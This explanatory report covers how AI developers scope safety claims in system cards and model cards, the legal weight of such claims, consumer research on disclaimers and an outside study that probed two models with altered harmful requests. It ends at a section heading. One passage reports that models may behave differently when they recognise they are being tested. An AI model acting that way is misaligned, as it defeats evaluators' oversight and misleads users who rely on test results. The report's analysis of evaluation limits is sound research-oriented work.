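# What narrowly scoped safety claims in AI documentation commit developers to

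## What is a narrowly scoped safety claim?

A narrowly scoped safety claim is a developer's statement about the safety of an AI system, limited by one or more stated conditions. A developer might write that a model refused dangerous requests "in our tests", or that staff "found no evidence" of a fault. The words that set the limit are called the scope condition.

Developers have good technical reasons to limit their safety claims to specific conditions. A language model gives different answers under different prompts, settings and versions, and no test covers them all, so a flat statement that a model "is safe" would go beyond any possible evidence. Scope conditions also protect the developer by narrowing what a customer, an injured person or a regulator can later hold it to. How much legal protection they give depends on who relied on the statement, which document it came from and what the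 developer left out.

### The documents and their readers

The oldest of these documents is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a short text, written mainly for data scientists, that explains what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Google still publishes model cards. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises "essential information" on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and reserves the right to update the card. Google DeepMind's next card, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable use and safety policies, so some of the conditions on the newer model are in the older model's card.

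A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with a model release, covering the model, its safeguards and the safety tests. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the whole product and not just the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. The labels are used loosely, though. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself as "this model card" in its introduction. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. A buyer comparing two vendors' limits may not find them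 in the same place, or at all.

Safety frameworks apply across a developer's models. A framework sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind presents its *Frontier Safety Framework* as "our current understanding" of how to anticipate and address such risks. The word "current" limits the scope of that claim to what the company understood at the time. Google DeepMind has issued four versions since May 2024, the latest in April 2026.

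Some developers also publish risk reports. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models at the time of publication. Anthropic said the February 2026 report was meant to evaluate the degree to which its systems "pose catastrophic risk". Regulators, outside researchers and journalists are the most likely readers.

Corporate buyers more often start at a trust center, the web page where a vendor posts security and compliance statements, certificates and audit reports. Security and procurement staff use it to fill in their checklists. Anthropic lists its certifications for information security and AI management there, and states at the top of the list that it covers only commercial products such as its API (the interface other companies use to build on its models). Users of the consumer plans have to look at a different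 page.

Terms of service are the contract that the developer's lawyers write and every customer accepts by signing up. They usually contain disclaimers, which are meant to exclude or limit a promise or a liability. Nothing requires these terms to match the tone of the marketing. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" without giving a test, date or setting. The system card for the same model contains many tests, dates and settings.

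Few people read all of the documentation for an AI model. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and warned that a journalist or a hiring manager may see only the shortest of them. Mamirov and colleagues list hospitals, schools and public agencies among the institutions that depend on this documentation but wrote none of it.

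### Kinds of scope condition

Developers limit their claims in at least seven ways, and documents from 2026 supply an example of each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on prompts that the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary users may meet fewer failures than the scores suggest, but the scores give no estimate of how many failures they will meet.

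A safety claim can be limited to a particular version of a model, since developers save many snapshots during training. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. It does so for several of the biological weapons tests, because the released model would have refused the tasks. A version limit can also cover a whole family of models. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation group METR, examines a February 2026 argument that covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. A claim limited to certain models still needs evidence about those models.

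A safety claim may apply only to a particular setting or safeguard. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (plus or minus 14 points) through the API with no system prompt (standing instructions from an operator). On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, which does have a system prompt, the same model responded appropriately 94% of the time (plus or minus 7 points). A business that builds a counselling app on the API and quotes the 94% figure is quoting a result for a different product. Safeguards can also cover some users and not others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against biological weapons assistance did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

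A safety claim can be limited to a particular date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the company's models and actions as of July 15. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. A reader who still relied on the February rating in September would have been using a judgment the company had withdrawn.

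A safety claim can be limited to a particular risk category or threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 addressed harm caused largely by the model's own actions, excluding cases in which people's deliberate misuse is central, and called the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's "CB-2" threshold, which a model crosses when it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A model well below that threshold can still cause other harms, such as giving terrible advice to a distressed teenager.

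A safety claim can be limited to what the developer knows. Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. The statement describes the result of a search, so its value depends on how hard the company and its outside testers looked.

A developer can narrow a safety claim by stating it as an opinion. Anthropic, for example, writes that "we believe" its mitigations make catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, though not negligible. That wording makes the claim about the company's belief rather than the risk itself.

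Most real claims carry several of these conditions at once. The 60% figure above holds for one test, one snapshot and one setting, without production safeguards. The placement of the conditions also matters. Samadi argues that uncertainty attached to a particular method, version or threshold shows a reader how far the evidence reaches, but that uncertainty stated only as a general disclaimer "protects the organisation without informing the reader". Samadi's distinction concerns documentation, but courts and regulators draw a similar one when they ask whether a qualification was prominent enough to change what people understood.

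### How safety engineers classify claims

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power make conditional safety claims inside a stricter form, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and arranged the claims in them under three main headings:

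- An assertion-based claim states safety outright ("acceptably safe for document summarisation") or relative to a comparator, such as the previous version.
- A constrained claim states that the system is safe within defined operating limits, for example with text-only input from authorised employees.
- A capability-limited claim rests on something the system cannot or will not do, either because its designers withheld the tools and access or because the model lacks the ability or refuses.

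Parts of the system cards fit this scheme easily. OpenAI's report that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor across all safety evaluations is a comparative claim. Anthropic's statement about the CB-2 threshold is a claim of limited capability.

The most common scope conditions fit the taxonomy less well. A constraint in a safety case specifies the conditions of use under which the developer asserts that the system is safe, so the developer is making a promise about future use within those conditions. "In our pre-release tests" specifies only the conditions under which the developer observed the system, and a claim limited this way is a report of past behavior. Phrases such as "we have not found" and "we believe" have no counterpart in the taxonomy because they describe what the developer knows or believes rather than the system itself.

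Lee and colleagues also distinguish claims from evidence and from the argument that connects them. By that standard, a refusal rate is evidence rather than a safety claim, and someone still has to state what it is evidence for and why it is enough. Even the specialist literature is often weak here. The review found comparative claims with no defined baseline or threshold, and at most about a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after deployment. Much of the legal difficulty starts when a developer publishes the number without the argument and readers supply their own.

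### Three specimen claims

Suppose that the developer of an invented chatbot, Model M, publishes these sentences in its system card:

(a) "In pre-release tests at default settings, Model M refused 970 of 1,000 requests for self-harm instructions."

(b) "In 300 test conversations we saw no case in which it encouraged self-harm."

(c) "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low."

Read literally, (a) is a claim about a past test. It is false if the count is wrong, if the settings were not the default ones, or if the developer tested something other than Model M. It also discloses 30 failures. It may imply much more, namely that the 1,000 requests resemble what real users type, that the released product behaves like the tested one, and that 97% is good enough. Chance in the choice of requests accounts for only about one percentage point either way. The meanings of "refused" and "requests"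 are larger sources of uncertainty. Anthropic noticed its own model declining an explicit request and then giving related details. In one test, it would not name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. A strict grader marks that answer as a failure, and a lenient one might not. Results for single requests can also differ from results for long conversations. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm but scored 60% on a separate test of long conversations. A developer could therefore publish (a) truthfully about a model that does badly by the twentieth message.

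Read literally, (b) means that certain people or software looked at 300 conversations and noticed no encouragement of self-harm. Many readers will take it to mean that the model does not encourage self-harm, which is more than the test can show. If encouragement occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 1%. So a clean result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost one in a hundred, or nearly 10,000 cases in a million similar conversations. This calculation also assumes that the testers would have recognised encouragement when they saw it. OpenAI added a similar caution to its Astra card six days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

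Taken literally, (c) reports that the developer holds a belief, and it is false only if the developer does not hold it. It gives no figures for "serious" or "low", and "users" leaves out everyone else whom a user might hurt. But a reader will probably also assume that the developer has investigated, that the results support the belief, and that nobody in the company is withholding a study that suggests otherwise.

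### How a statement can bind its maker

Under US law, a published sentence can have legal consequences in four main ways. EU law has a version of each, but the details differ.

In the law of sales, a statement of fact, a promise or a description that becomes part of the bargain is an express warranty, and the product must match it. The seller need not have used the word "warranty" or meant to give one, and a buyer who shows that the product fell short does not also have to show that the seller was careless. The dispute over (a) would be about whether the developer warranted only that the tests came out as reported, or that the product will go on refusing at about that rate.

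Someone injured by a product may never have read the system card or agreed to anything. Their claim rests on a defect in the product, a missing or inadequate warning, or the developer's negligence, and a safety statement serves mainly as evidence. The developer can cite the 30 failures in (a) as a disclosure, but the injured person's lawyer can use them as proof that the company knew before release that the model sometimes supplies instructions for self-harm.

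Deception law judges a statement by what it leads its audience to believe. For consumers, the test is the net impression, which is the overall message a reasonable person takes from the statement, including its fine print. Authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission also expect a business to have adequate evidence before it makes an objective claim, a requirement called substantiation. Securities law separately protects investors from false or misleading statements that affect their decisions. An investor who sues for fraud must generally prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The Commission does not have to prove this in an ordinary deception case.

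Finally, a legislature can require a developer to publish safety information, to follow its own published framework, or not to make false statements about risk. Developers have begun to separate documents about voluntary commitments from those about legal duties. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public page on its voluntary commitments, while its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets legal duties in California and the EU. The same sentence can have a different status in each document. A public authority usually enforces these statutory duties, and a member of the public who has been harmed may have no right to sue under them.

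Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and courts usually give no remedy for it. Calling a model "the world's most intelligent" may well be puffery. "Aligned" is harder to classify because developers now measure alignment and publish the scores. A half-truth is a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. If the maker of Model M published (a) but had an unpublished second test in which long conversations went wrong 40% of the time, (a) would still be accurate. Whether the omission counted would depend on materiality, which is whether a statement or omission would matter to a reasonable reader's decision. The relevant reader depends on the case, since a parent choosing an app and an investor valuing the company may care about different facts, or about the same fact for different reasons.

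### How much weight a case can carry

Much of the legal evidence about AI safety statements comes from lawsuits that no court has finally decided, so the stage of each case matters.

A complaint contains one side's allegations and is written to persuade. It proves only that someone was willing to sign and file it.

The defendant will often ask the judge to dismiss the case at once. The judge then assumes that the plausible facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. A ruling that the case may proceed is therefore evidence about the law, but it is almost no evidence about what the company did. It also allows the plaintiff to demand internal documents, which for an AI developer may include unpublished test results.

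A settlement ends the dispute by agreement, usually with no admission of fault and no precedent for other courts. Companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones, to save money or avoid publicity. When a regulator settles, the order binds the company that agreed to it, and other companies study it for signs of what the regulator will pursue next.

Only a final judgment settles what happened and how the law applies. A court can reach one after a trial, or without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. A trial court's judgment binds only the parties, and the losing side can appeal. Only appeal courts make rulings that the courts below them must follow in later cases.

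## How do customers understand hedged safety claims?

How readers understand a scoped claim partly determines what it commits the developer to. Consumer protection authorities, for instance, look at the net impression an advertisement leaves, and a qualification that nobody notices or understands does little to change that impression. Researchers have tested how people read qualified claims for more than twenty years, mostly with advertisements and food labels. Their work on AI is newer and mostly concerns trust in a chatbot's answers rather than the documents that developers publish about a model.

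### "Up to" claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) paid for one of the clearest experiments. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, tested a print advertisement for replacement windows on 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five parts of the United States. The original advertisement promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. A second version dropped the words "up to". A third kept them and added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. Each person looked at one version, handed it back and answered questions about it. The table gives the main answers from the 344 people who could identify the product.

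| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" plus the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a 47% saving without mentioning "up to" | 36% | 48% | 27% |
| Took the advertisement to mean that half or more of users could expect about 47% | 48% | 41% | 46% |
| Personally expected an average saving of 45% to 50% | 40% | 39% | 26% |
| Mean estimate of the average saving | 37% | 38% | 36% |

The words "up to" made no statistically significant difference to any of these answers. With about 115 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the 12-point gap in the first row falls just short of significance. The sample size is a weaker explanation for the second row, where slightly more of the people who saw "up to" thought that the full saving was common, the opposite of the expected effect.

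The box with the average worked somewhat better. About a quarter of the people who saw it put the average saving at 25%, compared with 6% or 7% of people in the other groups, but the mean estimate hardly changed. Only 30 of the 115 people in that group remembered both the box and its figure. Those 30 were much less likely than the rest to think that all or almost all users would save 47% (7% compared with 27%), but about as likely to think that at least half would save that much.

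The whole claim appeared in one size and style of type, so small print cannot explain the result. Hastak told Today that people probably saw the qualifying words but had met them so often that they no longer treated them as a limit. About 61% of respondents also inferred that the company had run tests to support its claim. That figure fell to 46% after Hastak and Murphy corrected for people who agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. The word "proven" in the advertisement may have contributed to this belief.

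### "Results not typical"

Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, tested disclaimers of different strengths on 200 users of dietary supplements. All of them got a promotional letter, and most also got a booklet of 18 testimonials from satisfied customers. Some booklets had no disclaimer, while others carried one of four, in bold 14-point type inside a box on every page. The two strongest were "You are not likely to have similar results" and "These testimonials do not prove our product works."

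None of the four disclaimers significantly reduced the share of readers who thought the supplement would help at least half of its users. For chronic pain, that share was 79% with no disclaimer, 71% with the first strong disclaimer and 68% with the second. For low energy, it was higher with every disclaimer than without one. When interviewers asked what the booklet had communicated, one of the 132 people who had seen a disclaimer mentioned it. Between 27% and 48% could recall its meaning when asked directly, so many readers had noticed the warning and believed the testimonials anyway.

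Hastak and Mazis acknowledged the limits of their study. Each group had about 35 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect of ten points. Four in five respondents were 60 or older, and 18 testimonials are a lot for one small box to counteract. In the FTC's *Life in the (Medi)fast lane* (2012), a commentary on a settlement over weight-loss advertising, staff nevertheless advised other marketers that "results will vary" disclaimers "aren't likely to disclaim anything".

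### Strong evidence and weak evidence

In the studies closest to AI documentation, people judged how good the science behind a claim was. These studies came after *Pearson v. Shalala*, a 1999 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been allowing health claims on labels only where qualified experts largely agreed that the evidence supported them. The court faulted the agency for not considering whether a disclaimer about the quality of the evidence could fix a claim that fell short of that standard. A disclaimer can do this only if shoppers understand it.

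*Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims* (Derby and Levy, 2005) reports a study of how 1,920 shoppers in five malls understood hedged health claims. The shoppers looked at labels for orange juice, tuna, eggs and spaghetti sauce, each with a claim about a disease, and rated how certain the science was from 1 to 7. Some labels described the evidence in words, from strongest to weakest: "promising but not conclusive", "limited" and not conclusive, and "very limited and preliminary". Others used school grades from B to D.

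Shoppers' ratings showed no significant downward trend from the strongest worded disclaimer to the weakest, whether the disclaimer came before or after the claim. Grades did produce the right order. But for tuna and eggs, shoppers who saw a grade of B or C thought the science was more certain than shoppers who saw the same claim with no disclaimer, perhaps because a grade suggested that somebody had checked. The grades that matched the evidence had no significant effect on how healthy shoppers thought the food was, so neither result depended on shoppers liking the product less.

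Derby and Levy also removed the word "may" from claims such as "may reduce the risk of cancer". Across the four foods, the change had no significant effect on how certain the science seemed to shoppers. Shoppers who read a one-page briefing on the evidence, even one that highlighted major weaknesses, rated the science no lower than those who had seen only a plain health claim.

A larger study had more mixed results. In the FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, 7,440 people each viewed one of 124 combinations of product and label online in 2007. Disclaimers describing limited or weak evidence lowered people's ratings of the science, but those describing moderately good evidence, the next level up, often did not. The FDA concluded that no scheme it tried could consistently distinguish claims with moderately good evidence from those with full scientific backing. In another study,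 by the International Food Information Council, only 22% of consumers could put the disclaimers in the right order, according to Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims*. Guessing the order of three disclaimers would succeed about 17% of the time.

Some qualifications do work if they are blunt enough. *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*, an item in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, reports an FTC finding that "strong" disclaimers can significantly change how much proof people think a claim has. In a copy test of food advertisements, the FTC also saw no sign that qualifying disclosures kept people from taking in truthful good news, although it had not designed the test to settle that question. This research gives companies little reason to fear that a clear warning will obscure an honest claim.

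These findings suggest that many readers of specimen (c) about Model M, "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low", would understand it as "the risk is low", because "we believe" is about as mild a hedge as "may". Readers of (b) would probably come away with "no case" but not "300 test conversations". Specimen (a) is the most likely of the three to be understood as written because it states the failures as a number. The box in the windows advertisement also gave a number, a competing figure, but most of its readers did not take it in.

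### What is known about AI

No published study appears to have measured who reads system cards or what readers conclude from them. No experiment appears to have tested how people expect the released product to behave after reading a sentence like (b). Such an experiment would be cheap. Half the participants could see the claim with its scope condition and half without it, and all could then guess how often the model fails in ordinary use.

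Researchers have instead tested warnings about a chatbot's answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the contents of two glass jars from photographs. After answering once, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. One group also saw a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow good advice and reject bad advice, on the logic questions but not on the jars. Across the three kinds of intervention they tested, people generally relied less on bad advice but also relied less on good advice.

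There is little other evidence on such notices. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists an experiment that used the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning with medical students working on diagnoses. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people about short advisory texts and found that a disclaimer's position and boldness made no significant difference to how much they felt it had influenced them. But people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as everyone else, so the question probably did not measure influence. More interestingly, one respondent felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

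Experience with an AI assistant might affect people's trust more than warnings do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

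The result from Jones and colleagues is relevant to anyone who relies on a safety claim, although they did not test disclaimers. A school that buys a chatbot will not learn how often it mishandles conversations about self-harm unless someone reports them. The claim in the system card may be the only information the school ever has, and if the school misreads it, nothing in daily use will correct the mistake.

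How well the older experiments apply depends on where people encounter the claim. The findings probably hold for a manager skimming a launch post or a sales slide, who reads much like a shopper glancing at a windows advertisement. They apply less well to an engineer who has chosen to open a long system card and is looking for the test conditions. The older studies also tested vague qualifiers on cheap, familiar goods. People may read more carefully when a purchase is expensive or a child's safety is involved, though Hastak and Mazis got their results from people with breathing problems and chronic pain, who had reason to pay attention.

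### What a trust center certificate covers

Corporate buyers rarely rely on one sentence. They collect documents, and a vendor's trust center often provides a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which both look like proof of safety.

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on the controls at a service company. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the company chooses whether to add the others. Its management also describes the system to be examined, and the opinion covers only that system. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve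 months.

These controls include who can reach customer data, how staff approve changes to software and what happens after an intrusion. They matter a great deal to a customer about to upload confidential files, but have little to do with what a model tells its users. The processing integrity category covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time, measured against the company's own commitments. Its name can mislead customers because it sounds like a check on the accuracy of answers. A service could satisfy it by delivering a chatbot's answers in full and on time, even if they contain bad advice.

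ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, comes closer to safety. It covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its work on AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certificate states its scope, which may be the whole company or only some of its products. The standard requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people, but it does not set a refusal rate or any other pass mark for a model. A company could therefore keep its certificate while releasing a model that fails fairly often, provided it had assessed the risk and dealt with it under its own procedures.

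Suppose a school district wants to buy a study assistant built on Model M. In a questionnaire, the district asks the vendor, "Has an independent party assessed the safety of your AI?" The vendor answers yes and links to its trust center, where the district's procurement officer finds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June. Both are genuine and current, so the officer marks the question as passed.

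Neither auditor had asked Model M for self-harm instructions. The developer released the model in August, after the SOC 2 period had ended. The 30 failures in specimen (a) are in the system card, which the questionnaire did not cover. Every document was accurate, and the vendor's answer was defensible if "safety" meant security and governance. The officer took "independent" to describe tests of the model, but the developer had run those tests itself. The contract would determine what the district could recover from the vendor.

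No study shows how often buyers make this mistake. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which procurement teams would draw "a concise assurance profile" from a machine-readable system card and use it to answer their questionnaires. Buyers would then at least consider the model's own test results, but in a shortened form that could easily omit a scope condition.

A buyer looking for independent results on a particular model will often find none. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported results for the same pair, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

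### Model cards for developers who build on open models

Some business customers download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and build a product on it. They have no vendor to question, so the model card may be all the safety information they get.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Nearly all of them (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids. That figure covers policies that a reader could find through the model card or license. It excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up about a fifth of the sample, because neither their cards nor their licenses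 refer to it.

The number of downloads had almost no statistical relationship with how much a model card contained about safety and governance. The developer mattered a good deal, and cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than Qwen's did. Counting terms is a crude measure, however, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any tests.

More seriously, Chae and colleagues report that the safety sections often rely on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the model was tested, which failures were found or what kind of attack defeats its safeguards. They do not count how many cards have this fault. Mamirov and colleagues saw something similar in their smaller sample of 100 cards. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and the cards frequently mentioned limitations without describing them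 in any depth.

A company building a counselling app can do almost nothing with "may generate harmful content". The company cannot tell whether harmful content appears once in ten conversations or once in a hundred thousand, or whether it starts with the first message or the twentieth. It also has no baseline for checking its own modified version of the model. Specimen (a) is narrower and more useful because it gives a count, a type of request and a setting. The company could run a similar test on its own product and compare the results.

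### Do expert readers need the qualifications?

Chae and colleagues give one reply to the consumer research when they defend their proposal for fuller safety cards. They accept that mandatory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform the public, but argue that model cards address "more sophisticated and technically capable" readers, for whom disclosure is less likely to be a burden or a waste.

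They don't test how well such readers understand a card, but the argument has some support. In early 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they need from evaluation reports. Ten of them discussed the problem of reducing a test with many parts to a single score, which removes the detail that makes a claim defensible. These readers were asking for more scope conditions. Engineers have good reason to want them, because Anthropic's self-harm results for one model differed so much between the API and the consumer site.

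Experts often do not get the conditions they need. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and that developers omitted these settings more often than outside testers did. So experts usually complain that a claim is too loosely specified, while the consumer studies suggest that ordinary readers barely notice specifications. A developer can serve both groups by stating the exact conditions in the system card and putting the main limit in plain words, preferably with a number, wherever it repeats the claim.

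The appeal to expert readers also holds only if the person who reads the card makes the decision. In a large organisation, an engineer may study the test conditions and then send a manager one figure. If the engineer leaves out "at default settings", the manager is in much the same position as the shopper who read "up to" in the claim about windows, but hasn't seen the qualifier at all.

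## Can outsiders test the claims in a system card?

Outsiders can test some of the claims in a system card by sending the model requests and reading its answers. Other claims concern the developer's training methods, internal monitoring or beliefs, and outsiders can check those only if the developer grants access. The law may also require a business to hold evidence for its claims, but the public may not be able to see that evidence.

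### What a test result can support

The 300 clean conversations in specimen (b) are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. This limit comes from the statistical rule of three, which says that when *n* independent and representative tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 3/300 here.

Strong claims therefore need very large tests. Supporting a claim of "fewer than one in 10,000" takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and "fewer than one in a million" takes about three million. Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. A model that fails in 0.5% of conversations has a 22% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure. A developer that tested five versions of such a model could expect about one to pass, and could truthfully publish (b) about that version without readers learning of the other four.

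The bound also rises if the tests overlap or the graders miss failures. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scripts and ran each one ten times. If the model nearly always responds to a script the same way, the 300 conversations provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound rises to about 10%. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the original bound doubles to 2%.

Specimen (a) reports that the model failed to refuse 30 of 1,000 requests for self-harm instructions. At that 3% rate, it would fail on about 30,000 of a million similar requests, or between about 20,000 and 42,000 allowing for chance. But such requests make up a small part of ordinary use. If one conversation in a thousand contained one, a million conversations would produce about 30 failures. A journalist who applied the 3% rate to every conversation would overstate the number of failures a thousandfold.

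Outsiders would find it hard to prove (a) wrong. One more failure would not contradict it, because the developer has already disclosed 30. If a university team sent 1,000 requests of its own and Model M complied with 100 of them, the team would have good evidence that the model does worse on those requests, but not that the developer miscounted. To check the count, the team would need the original requests, the same model version and settings, and the grading rules. Specimen (b) is just as hard to disprove. A single case of encouragement would disprove the broad claim that Model M never encourages self-harm, but not the developer's statement about its 300 conversations.

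### Why real use may differ

The calculations above apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI system's behaviour varies with prompts, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and the context in which people use it. Many businesses also build on another company's model and have no control over its updates. A school district could buy a study assistant in September, relying on specimen (a), and be using a different version of Model M by spring.

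Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of its "harness", the software that turns it into an agent. She added that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A refusal rate measured on a bare model may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent built on it will behave.

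A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that this awareness is "more prevalent than we believe". METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, in its review of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Running more tests does not help, because a model that recognises tests could pass 30,000 of them and still behave badly with customers.

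Differences between testing and use can also make a model look worse than it is, as with the deliberately hard prompts in OpenAI's Astra tests.

### The LEST study

In October 2026, researchers at Oregon State University tested the safety claims in two system cards against the models the cards describe. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents their method, LEST. They treated each claim as a specification and asked whether anyone could test it by prompting the model. Safety testing more often starts from a benchmark that someone else has designed.

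The researchers used the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and looked at self-harm and mental health, violent and other harmful content, and bias. Three of them agreed on 56 safety claims. Of these, 29 were testable by prompting, and an existing benchmark of unsafe requests, SORRY-Bench, covered 17.

Of the other 27 claims, 18 described internal behaviour or a testing process that an outsider cannot observe or repeat, and 6 concerned one component, such as a guardrail, in isolation. No prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the last 3. Of the 31 claims about Claude Opus 4.8, 20 were testable, compared with 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5.

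The researchers selected 97 benchmark requests, and both models refused more than 95% of them. The researchers then sent each model 1,836 altered versions. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original request seemed to comply with an altered one. Human reviewers checked all 312 and confirmed 19. In 159 cases, the altered request no longer had the harmful purpose of the original, and in many others the model had not really complied. An outsider who published the automated count would have accused the two companies of about 16 times as many failures as the reviewers confirmed.

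The benchmark covered nine claims that a failure to refuse could contradict, and the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of them. The evidence is thin because two answers from Claude Opus 4.8 account for five of the six contradictions. One was the model's only confirmed failure on self-harm and mental health, which counted against four separate claims. The other contradicted one claim about bias. The confirmed failures made up about 0.6% of the answers to altered versions of requests that the models had refused.

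The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about which claims a refusal test could contradict and which answers were real failures. They may also have missed some failures, because they checked only the answers that the automated graders had flagged. Moshood and colleagues describe the three claims that survived as "no counterexample observed", which is itself a scoped claim, and do not treat them as verified.

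When a test starts from a developer's own claims, the developer can improve its score by claiming less. GPT-5.5 had four confirmed failures on bias, against one for Claude Opus 4.8. None of the four contradicted GPT-5.5's system card, because the researchers had found no claims about bias in it.

Outsiders also can't disprove a candid admission by finding more failures. One claim in the study was that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", which another case of compliance would only support.

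This kind of testing can show that a broadly worded claim is false, perhaps with a single confirmed answer, but not that it is true for all requests. Nearly half of the claims cannot be tested with prompts at all. Testing also takes time, and by the time the study appeared, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a new system card.

### Should a benchmark's scope carry over?

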